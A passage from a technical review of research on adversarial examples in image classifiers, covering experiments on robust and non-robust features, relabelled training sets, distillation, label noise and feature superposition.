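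The choice of starting image should remove the non-robust features. Any pattern the robust model ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting photograph. That photograph was chosen without regard to the dog's label, so these patterns should not help predict the new image's label. The method assumes that matching the activations leaves all other features unchanged, which nobody can check directly. Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, with 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

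For comparison, they built a control set the same way from a standard model. The table shows how well classifiers performed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after standard training on each set.

| Training set | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustified, starting from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
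| Control, starting from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the original photographs gave only 4.49% accuracy on attacked images at ε = 0.25. The same training on the robustified set raised this to about 48%, although the new classifier never saw an attacked image during training. The control set did not produce the same gain, so the improvement depends on which model supplies the features and does not come from rebuilding the images alone.

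The control set started from photographs also shows that a classifier can learn from images that seem mislabelled. Its images tend to look more like the starting photograph than the one whose activations they match, so an image labelled "dog" may look like a ship. A classifier trained on these images still gets 87.68% of ordinary photographs right. Engstrom and colleagues called this set a perfect example of how models can do well without any information that people would find meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy is much lower with the control set started from noise because its images may not match real photographs well.

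Training on the robustified set recovers only part of the robustness of the adversarially trained model, which had 82.48% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues traced some of the shortfall by attacking the new classifier on three groups of images. Its accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified test images, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop is a failure to generalise to new images of the same kind, and the second comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

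A NeurIPS reviewer of Ilyas and colleagues' paper noticed that the robustified images look more typical of their classes, and asked whether they are also less varied. If they are, the procedure may change more than the balance of robust and non-robust features.

A weak attack could have made the new classifier look more robust than it is, so Ilyas and colleagues tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second type of attack, searching over step sizes for each. The classifier's accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. They also trained networks with different architectures from the model that supplied the features and got the same results. This makes it unlikely that the images just encode the first network's weights, though a new model could still copy that network's features.

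Li and colleagues later rebuilt the robustified set and used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, to test a model trained on it. The model's accuracy was 18.93% at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 2019 figure, and about 12% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or about 0.016 per value.

They also found that the result depends on data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping or cropping images during training. Adding random flips and crops raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 8.24% to 19.49%, while accuracy on unattacked images rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%. Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues had concluded from an earlier test that the robustified set gave no real robustness to L-infinity attacks, but they had trained without augmentation.

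These results support the limited claim that the data help make models vulnerable. But the size of the gain in robustness also depends on how the new classifier is trained. The robustified images also reflect what an adversarially trained model had already learned, so the robustness does not come from the original photographs alone.

### Learning from perturbations and being fooled by them

If adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar non-robust features, an architecture that learns well from one model's perturbations should also be easily fooled by them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

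The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks. This was still true when Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the second model chose the attacker's target class. Nakkiran suggested this stricter test, which matters because two models might misclassify the same difficult image without responding to the same pattern.

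Five architectures are a small sample, and they differ in many ways. Some may be better at learning from unusual data. Still, if transfer came only from shared faults, the relation would be hard to explain, since learning to detect those faults would not help a model classify ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues added a sixth point using perturbations that Nakkiran had designed not to transfer. New classifiers learned little from them, and the point fell close to the same trend line.

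Li and colleagues found that whether adversarial examples transfer between networks can depend more on how the networks learned than on their architecture. They made adversarial examples with networks that had learned from labels and others that had learned from unlabelled images, for instance through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar summaries to altered copies of the same image. Attacks transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between a network trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning, even when both had the same architecture.

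Learning from the perturbations followed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues used a contrastive model to build non-robust CIFAR-10 images from noise. A new network trained on these images by contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs after a simple classifier was fitted to its output. A network trained on them with labels reached only 18.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, a new label-trained network that learned from non-robust images made with a label-trained model reached 64.5% of the accuracy it could get from complete images. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figure was 14.1%.

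This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared features, but it also means that the features a network shares with others depend on its training task as well as on the images. Some of the apparent failure to transfer between tasks comes from the attacker's choice of goal. Adversarial examples made for the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler version of the attack, which pushed the network's summary of the altered image away from its summary of the original, lowered it to 33.2%.

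### Replications with other networks and images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiments with several datasets and kinds of attack. They used WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, for CIFAR-10, and a six-layer network for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. They tried L2 and L-infinity attacks, as well as L0 attacks, which change only a few pixels but can change them a lot.

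Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs and labelled each result with the attack's randomly chosen target class. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | Random labels | Shifted labels | Perturbed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
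| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |
| MNIST, L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| MNIST, L0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L0 | 10.5% | 1.31% | 26.2% |

The figure for CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks and shifted labels is very close to the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The random-label figure is higher than theirs, but the two studies used different networks and chose labels differently. Kumano and colleagues never label an image with its true class, which makes their test slightly harder because the visible object becomes weak evidence against the correct answer.

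The effect is not consistent, however. On MNIST, a classifier trained on L-infinity perturbations with shifted labels did no better than guessing. With L0 perturbations it was right less than 1% of the time, presumably because it had learned to match the visible digits to the shifted labels. Changing a few pixels may not be enough to outweigh a large, simple shape. The outcome of the shifted-label experiment can therefore depend on how strong the visible evidence is compared with the perturbation.

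The experiments with noise remove the visible object. They also address a possible objection to the relabelled photographs, that an image of a frog labelled "horse" might happen to have a horse in the background. Classifiers trained only on perturbed noise did better than guessing on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but learned nothing useful on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural photographs for a classifier to learn features that work on both.

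Their theory offers one explanation of how perturbations come to carry information about classes. It covers a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them resemble each other much. The sign of the network's output for a new image z is then the sign of

f(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1), λₙ is a positive weight, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar the two images are. An attack on this function adds a multiple of Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ to the image. If the classes are cats and dogs, the perturbation is a faint blend of all the training photographs, with the cats added and the dogs subtracted, or the reverse. It may look like noise, but it consists entirely of real images sorted by class.

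A second network trained on the relabelled images makes its decision from the sum of two terms:

(effect of the visible objects with their new labels) + ε · f(z) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖.

The second term always has the same sign as the first network's output. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel as the number of images N grows. For a test image that slightly resembles all the training images, the first term grows no faster than d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the second grows as d/√N. With enough images, the second term is larger, so the new network's output has the same sign as the first network's. The cancellation can fail for a test image that closely resembles one or a few of the training images.

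The reviewer who asked about the robustified images also asked how sensitive the relabelling result was to ε. In this simplified setting, the influence of the perturbation is proportional to ε. But the proof requires ε to shrink as the training set grows, which does not happen in real experiments.

The theory also explains random labels better than shifted ones. With two classes, shifting reverses every label, so training on the visible objects consistently pushes the network toward the wrong class, and their effects do not cancel out. To handle this case, Kumano and colleagues assumed that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. Some experiments support that assumption, but it is close to what the shifted-label experiment was meant to show. Their main results support the view that perturbations contain information about classes, but these results hold whether the features in a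 perturbation are robust or non-robust, so they do not settle what kind of information it is.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, proves a similar result without requiring the training images to be nearly orthogonal. The new result holds for any data distribution, provided the network has two layers and is wide enough. The first result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of unusually simple data, but the networks are still much simpler than a ResNet-50.

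The evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the relations between them, is less direct. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) found that these networks rely heavily on features that survive changes such as shuffling the patches, even when people can no longer tell what the image shows. This suggests that transformers also use predictive patterns that people would not accept as evidence. But the experiment does not test whether a small perturbation can reverse those patterns, so they may not be non-robust in the 2019 sense.

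Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on non-robust images, and it learned far less from them than a ResNet trained on labels. But the transformer learned by filling in hidden patches, so its poor result may be due to the training task rather than the architecture.

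## Other explanations of why relabelled training works

A classifier trained on relabelled adversarial examples might do well on ordinary photographs without learning any non-robust features. In comments published in Distill in 2019, Gabriel Goh suggested that the attack adds faint traces of robust features to the images, and Eric Wallace suggested that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new classifier partly copies the old one.

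### Robust features that leak into the images

PGD follows the gradient of the whole network, and a standard network uses both robust and non-robust features. The attack therefore pushes both kinds towards the target class. The push is too small to reverse a robust feature, but it always shifts the feature slightly towards the new label.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this with a single feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. With random labels, there are four equally common cases.

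| Photograph | New label | Feature before attack | Feature after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −1 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1 | −1.1 |

If we write the label "cat" as 1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times feature is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, which is enough for a classifier that uses only this feature, because any positive weight on it gives the correct answer for every ordinary cat and dog. With 10,000 training images, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01, so a leak of 0.1 would be easy to detect. In principle, then, a new classifier trained on the random-label set could reach perfect accuracy using a robust feature alone.

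With shifted labels, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so only the two middle rows of the table apply. The average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The leak is just as large, but it is far too small to outweigh the visible animal, so a classifier that learns from this feature misclassifies every ordinary photograph.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this effect on CIFAR-10. As robust features, he used the ten outputs of a linear classifier trained to resist attacks, each a weighted sum of pixel values for one class. Because these features are linear, he could calculate their robustness exactly instead of estimating it with an attack.

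The 2019 definition covers only two classes, so Goh checked his ten features against two possible extensions of it. The first requires a feature's correlation with at least one class to stay non-negative under every L2 change of up to 0.25. The second requires the features to come from a model whose predictions stay the same under all such changes for at least 80% of test images. The features met both standards.

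He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, giving it only the ten features, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 23.5% for the random-label set and 6.81% for the shifted-label set, compared with 10% for guessing.

Goh concluded that robust features could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5% "out of 88%" from training on the random-label set. The 88% looks like a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9% for the random-label version of Restricted ImageNet, but 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. His other comparison, 6.81% out of 44%, matches the CIFAR-10 result. Engstrom and colleagues note in their overview of the discussion that Goh rebuilt both relabelled sets, so the 88% could instead come from his own run. The difference matters a little, because robust features gave 13.5 percentage points above guessing. That is about a sixth of the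 full classifier's gain if it reached 88%, and about a quarter if it reached 63.3%.

Both fractions are rough. Goh called his estimate a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might reveal more leakage than ten linear features. But his test measures what a classifier could learn from the traces, and a ResNet-50 trained on the same images might have ignored them in favour of something more predictive. Ilyas and colleagues got 25.2% with random-label perturbations from an adversarially trained model, which may be a useful second estimate because those perturbations should consist mostly of robust features.

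For the shifted-label set, Goh found no leakage. The score of 6.81% is below the 10% expected by chance, which is consistent with a model learning the wrong rule from robust features. Goh certified his features as robust only to changes of up to 0.25, while the attack on CIFAR-10 could make changes of up to 0.5, so the attack might have reversed some of them. But if it had reversed most of them, the score would have been above 10%. Goh judged it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy from the shifted-label set.

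Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the full classifier's predictions matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones, which is further evidence against leakage. The 43.7% from the shifted-label set is therefore more reliable evidence of non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

### Labels that carry information about a network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left the perturbations out altogether. His procedure was:

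1. Train a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data. It reached 63.1% on the test set.
2. Run it on the 50,000 training images and keep only the 18,768 that it got wrong.
3. Label each of these with the network's wrong answer, leaving the pixels unchanged.
4. Train a new ResNet-18 on them from scratch for 50 passes.

The new network never saw a correct label, yet it classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

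In his other experiment, Wallace trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it reached 99.1% accuracy, and then used it to label the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST. The network could only output digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled garments classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the garment images to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

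Wallace explained both results as distillation, the training of one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Although the labels are wrong for the images, they are the original network's outputs. A new network trained on enough of them can approximate the function that the original network computes, which is good at recognising digits. On this view, the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of learning from a model's errors, which can happen without the perturbations.

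This is easy to see with a linear classifier, which has d weights and a constant if its inputs have d values. Its exact scores on d + 1 randomly chosen inputs are enough to solve for all of these numbers, whatever the inputs depict. Knowing only which class it chose for each input still narrows down the weights, but more inputs are needed. In their reply to Wallace, Engstrom and colleagues argued that this analogy does not carry over to deep networks.

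Their argument used the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs, it is about d. For large neural networks it exceeds the number of training images, so many different networks can fit all the training labels but give different predictions on other images. They cited a failed 2018 attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

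This objection has some merit, but it concerns what a family of networks could fit in the worst case, not which of the many possible networks training will produce. In Wallace's own experiment, training produced one that could recognise digits. The type of input also seems to matter. Garment images worked for MNIST, but in the later CIFAR-10 experiments by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, networks trained on perturbed noise did no better than guessing.

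### What the new network copies

Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of the distillation account. They argued that the new classifier could not be copying the original network's weights, because the experiments also worked with different architectures, whose weights do not correspond. It must therefore be learning to use the same features, which was their own hypothesis. Their example was based on one of Wallace's mislabelled images, a horse against a green background. A half-trained network may have labelled the horse "frog" because it had learned that green suggests frogs. A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it classify ordinary photographs because frogs often appear against green. In World 1, the copied features would not help on the test set.

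They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples. These carry the labels a network gives them, as in the other experiments, yet new classifiers trained on them learn little. Training on a network's labels is therefore not always enough to recover what the network has learned.

Wallace gave a two-dimensional example that helps separate copying from useful features. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. He then perturbed the points by up to 0.12 per coordinate to make the network change its answers, labelled them with those wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network gave the correct label for 23 of the 32 original points, while guessing would get about 16.

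Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the new network copied the original without any predictive feature. But Wallace tested the new network on the same points that the original had memorised. On fresh points with random labels, neither network could be expected to do better than chance. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, so a copied function helps on them only if it picks up something true of photographs in general.

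A short calculation for a linear classifier shows how the two accounts fit together. Suppose the original classifier scores an image x by the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩, and an L2 attacker pushes each image towards a label t, which is 1 or −1. The perturbation is then εt · w/‖w‖. One step of training from zero on the simple loss used earlier sets the new weights to the average of label times input. If the inputs are the perturbations alone, the new weights are

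ε · w/‖w‖,

a perfect copy of the original up to scale, whatever w contains. If the inputs are whole photographs and every label is reversed, so that t = −y, the new weights are

−E[y · x] + ε · w/‖w‖.

The added term is the effect of the visible objects. Each new weight keeps the sign it had in w if the attacker's push is stronger than the pixel value's agreement with the true label, and has the wrong sign if the push is weaker. Training on reversed labels therefore copies mainly the fragile part of the original classifier.

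On this reading, little of the dispute remains. Wallace was right that a network can learn from apparently wrong labels without any perturbation, so such learning is not in itself evidence of non-robust features. His mislabelled photographs presumably contain plenty of robust features, such as a green background. To provide evidence of non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues need the shifted-label set, where the robust features mislead. Distillation describes how information gets from one network to the other, but it gives no reason to think that this information is useless or robust.

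### When a network provably learns from perturbations

The two 2024 papers by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki formalise the idea of copying. They prove that, under certain conditions, a new network trained on perturbations made with an original network gives the same answers as the original. This agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* illustrates the distinction with an experiment on pure noise. Kumano and colleagues gave random labels to noise inputs and trained a network with one hidden layer to fit them. They then attacked the network on fresh noise and trained a new network on the results. With 10,000 perturbed inputs of 10,000 values each, the new network recovered 99% of the original random labels, although it had never seen the inputs they belonged to. It had copied the labels the first network memorised,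 much as in Wallace's example with 32 points, but almost perfectly. With only 100 perturbed inputs it recovered 65%, and with unperturbed noise it did no better than guessing.

The table compares that paper's assumptions with those of *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Both papers cover only two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps.

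| Assumption | *Theoretical Understanding* | *Wide Two-Layer Networks* |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Attack | On a formula for the decision boundary | One gradient step on the network itself |
| Budget | Shrinks as the training set grows | Any |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Width of hidden layer | Any | Very large |

An important difference is that the budget in the earlier theory has to scale inversely with the square root of the number of training inputs. For 50,000 images, that makes it more than 200 times smaller than the usual scaling would allow, ignoring constant factors.

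The newer proof relies on lazy training. In a very wide network each weight barely moves during training, so for any given image almost every hidden unit stays switched on or off as it was at the random start. Kumano and colleagues used this to work out the direction of an attack on a training image xₙ. For the simplest loss, it is proportional to

(T/N) · Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder,

where T is the training time, N the number of training images and yₖ the label of image xₖ. With the usual ReLU units, Φ is the probability that a random hidden unit is on for both images. This is the same kind of blend as in the earlier theory, except that images similar to xₙ count for more. The blend can grow with training time and with the square root of the number of pixel values d, while the remainder stays roughly constant. Longer training and larger images should therefore produce perturbations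 that carry the training data more cleanly.

The main result concerns a new network trained on these perturbations with random labels. For a test image z, the original network's answer depends mostly on the sign of

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

and the new network's answer on the sign of

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩,

where rₙ is the perturbation of xₙ. Both expressions compare z with every training image and add up the results by class. They differ only in how much each comparison counts. With high probability the two networks agree on z if three conditions hold:

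1. f̂(z) is far enough from zero.
2. ĝ(z) is far enough from zero.
3. f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The theorem guarantees that the signs match only when z resembles the training images of one class much more consistently than those of the other. If the resemblances are mixed, the signs may differ.

The conditions also suggest when learning from perturbations should work well. If the budget grows with the square root of d, as is normal for L2 attacks, f̂ and ĝ can both grow in proportion to d while the thresholds they must exceed stay the same. Larger images therefore always help. A larger budget, more training images and longer training also help, but only up to a point, because each lowers some terms in the thresholds and leaves others unchanged. When the perturbations are added to photographs instead of used alone, the threshold for ĝ includes a term of order d/√N, so the new network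 needs more training images before the misleading labels on the visible objects cancel out.

The requirement on network width is harder to meet. For the simplest loss, the required number of hidden units grows with d² times the square of the total training time, and for a CIFAR-10 image d² alone is about 9.4 million. This bound is probably higher than necessary, because Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 hidden units were enough in a test with 1,000 inputs of 100 values each, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds.

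The larger difference between the theory and the 2019 experiments is network depth. A ResNet-50 builds up features over many layers, and attacks presumably exploit those features. For a network with one hidden layer, the only features that the theorems can show to be in a perturbation are blended training images. The leakage that Goh measured may therefore still help explain why relabelled training works.

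## Adversarial examples that come from the classifier and not the data

The shifted-label result shows that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs. Other perturbations may contain no such pattern and work only because the network has a fault. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples of this second kind.

### Fooling one network but not its copies

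PGD makes whatever change lowers the loss for the target class. If the attacker wants a dog classified as a plane, Nakkiran suggested, the gradient may well make the photograph a little bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a real clue, and any network trained on the same images should respond to it. A fault that arose by chance in one network should have no effect on the others. His attack therefore tries to change one network's answer while keeping similar networks correct:

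1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This is the network to fool.
2. Train ten more ResNet-18s on the same task, each from different random starting weights.
3. Run PGD on each photograph, but at every step lower the sum of the first network's loss for the target class and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct class.

He then tested the resulting images on a new ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. The table gives the share of images that each network assigned to the attacker's target class.

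| Attack | Network under attack | New network |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack worked almost as well when it also had to keep the other ten networks correct. Nearly every photograph evidently has a nearby image that one network misclassifies and its copies classify correctly, although PGD doesn't usually find it.

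Nakkiran also repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. The next table shows how often the newly trained classifier gave ordinary test images their true label and how often it gave them the shifted label.

| Perturbations in the training set | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |
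| L2, ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on images with his perturbations, the classifier learned little except to give the visible object the wrong label. This is the expected result in World 1, where a perturbation contains nothing that helps classify ordinary photographs.

The figures of 2.5% and 2.8% may slightly exaggerate how few useful patterns these perturbations contain. Lowering the ten networks' loss for the correct class can add patterns typical of that class, so a perturbed dog image may contain extra evidence for "dog" while carrying the shifted label. Such patterns would push the new classifier further towards the wrong rule. But the perturbations clearly lack the useful patterns that ordinary PGD adds.

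A separate problem is that the results for ordinary PGD differ across experiments. In the original experiment, the new classifier matched the true labels much more often than the shifted ones (43.7% versus 16.2%). In Nakkiran's L2 version, it matched the true labels only slightly more often, and in his L-infinity version, it matched the shifted labels more often.

Nakkiran allowed L2 changes of up to 2.5, five times the original 0.5, and L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, which can add up to an L2 distance of about 1.7 over a CIFAR-10 image. Larger perturbations make the training images less like the ordinary photographs in the test set, though they might also be expected to contain stronger non-robust features and so favour the true labels. Nakkiran also used a smaller network than the original experiment did, and 10 PGD steps instead of 100, so the cause is hard to isolate. The choice of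 norm can't be the whole reason, since Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki later got 51.5% on the true labels with L-infinity attacks.

So which of the two rules the new classifier relies on more depends on the attack and the training. The weaker conclusion still holds, because 23.7% is more than twice the rate for guessing and almost ten times the 2.5% from perturbations designed to contain no useful features.

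### Black and white squares

Fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 could still somehow make its classifiers faulty, so Nakkiran's other example uses data without them. Each image is a black or white square the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Black pixels have a value of −1 and white pixels a value of 1, with a random shift of up to 0.1 added to each. White squares have one label and black squares the other, but a tenth of the labels are wrong.

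Average brightness predicts the label nine times in ten, so its usefulness is 0.8. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.01, its robust usefulness is still 0.79, and a classifier based on brightness would withstand any change smaller than 0.9. The random shifts are unrelated to the label. This dataset therefore has no fragile pattern to learn, leaving aside artificial functions of the kind that led Nakkiran to call the 2019 definition vacuous.

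Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, which must include nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was still robust.

The wrong labels make the network vulnerable to attack. A white square mislabelled as black differs from thousands of other white squares only in its pattern of random shifts. To give it the wrong label and its neighbours the right one, the network has to change its output sharply over a very small distance. An attacker can exploit these sharp changes on new images too.

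Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a general version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose the images fall into tight clusters, each containing a single class, and each training label has some chance of being wrong. With enough training images, almost every cluster will contain at least one wrong label. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly then gives a wrong answer somewhere in each of these clusters, and an attacker who can change an image enough to cross the cluster can reach that wrong answer from any image in it.

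The squares of each colour form one cluster, in which any two squares differ by at most 0.2 per value. The theorem's formula requires about 106 training images for a 99% chance that an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can defeat any perfectly fitted classifier on every image. Nakkiran's network could be fooled with a budget of 0.01, a twentieth of that. Memorised images therefore can't be its only weak points, and Sanyal and colleagues accept that real networks are more vulnerable than their theorem implies.

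They also found wrong labels in the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that standard networks had fitted and adversarially trained ones had not. In one experiment they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. It must still have fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels. As the share of random labels increased, a standard network's errors under attack rose much faster than its errors on ordinary digits.

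Label noise is therefore a cause of vulnerability, but probably a minor one for the standard datasets. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing the noisy labels would not be enough to make a network robust.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the MIT group, accepted both of Nakkiran's constructions as compatible with their thesis and called the squares a neat demonstration of something theory had already predicted. They were less willing to accept his view that PGD attacks the classifier's faults and also leaks some features. If the leak were small, they argued, a classifier trained on the shifted-label set would mostly follow the visible objects, and theirs had not. That answer works for their own experiment, but in Nakkiran's L-infinity version the classifier did mostly follow the visible objects.

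### How often ordinary attacks exploit a fault

Nakkiran's attack has to search for faults, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attack finds one. Crawford and colleagues estimated that frequency with the score described earlier, which is near zero when a perturbation hardly affects four retrained copies of the network. They call these perturbations adversarial bugs.

The table shows their results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 100 steps of L-infinity PGD. The last two columns cover only successful attacks.

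| ε | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, about two thirds of the successful attacks mostly exploit a quirk of one network, but almost none do at 8/255, a common budget in research on L-infinity attacks. Crawford and colleagues found a similar pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

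The percentages are easy to misread because they count only successful attacks, and the number of those changes with the budget. At 1/255 about a third of the attacks succeed, so low-scoring examples make up roughly 22% of all test images. At 3/255 they make up about 38%. As the budget grows, faults at first become more common, and later attacks on predictive features replace them.

The network may still have faults within 8/255, despite the 0.2% result at that distance. Nakkiran's attack used the same budget and succeeded on 98.6% of images. PGD uses its full budget and keeps strengthening the target class after it has fooled the network. With a large budget, it will usually change predictive patterns too, even if exploiting a fault would have been enough.

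A test by Crawford and colleagues also supports the distinction. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images, the same kinds of alteration used in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. A pattern that helps classify photographs should survive a flip or a slight crop, since the network has learned to recognise classes despite such changes.

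The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. It reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the network's predictive features harder to alter. An average L2 change of 0.38 was enough with or without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

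Crawford and colleagues also tested whether bugs explain the weakness of the robustified set. Standard training on their version of the set gave 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the standard-trained network scored below 0.1, so most of them altered predictive patterns. Non-robust features had apparently returned, although the images were supposed to leave them out. Crawford and colleagues think this happened because robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, which a new network can learn separately.

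All these figures depend on the assumption that copies of a network share its features but not its faults. If something in the training data caused the same fault in every copy, a perturbation that exploited it would fool them all, so it would count as a predictive feature. The work on superposition describes one way this could happen.

### Three features in two dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains fur", that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks often store more features than a layer has dimensions, and called this superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can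 still recover each one to within a stated error.

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features, with values a₁, a₂ and a₃ that are usually zero. The best it can do by symmetry is to give each feature an arrow of length one and set the arrows 120 degrees apart. To store the three values, it multiplies each arrow by its value and adds the results. To read feature 1 back, a later layer measures how far the sum points along arrow 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so

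reading of feature 1 = a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃.

Each reading picks up minus half of each of the other features. This unwanted part is called interference.

Interference does no harm when only one feature is present. If feature 2 is present alone, with a value of 1, the three readings are −½, 1 and −½. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the original values of 0, 1 and 0. But if features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads as ½, and if all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The benefit of representing an extra feature can outweigh these errors if such combinations seldom occur in the network's training data.

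An attacker can create these combinations on purpose. To reduce the reading of feature 1, the attacker lowers a₁ and raises the other two values. If each value can change by at most ε, the reading can fall by 2ε, twice as much as if every feature had its own unit. For an attacker with an L2 limit, the factor is √1.5, or about 1.2. More generally, if k directions of length one are spread evenly over m dimensions, the L2 factor is √(k/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

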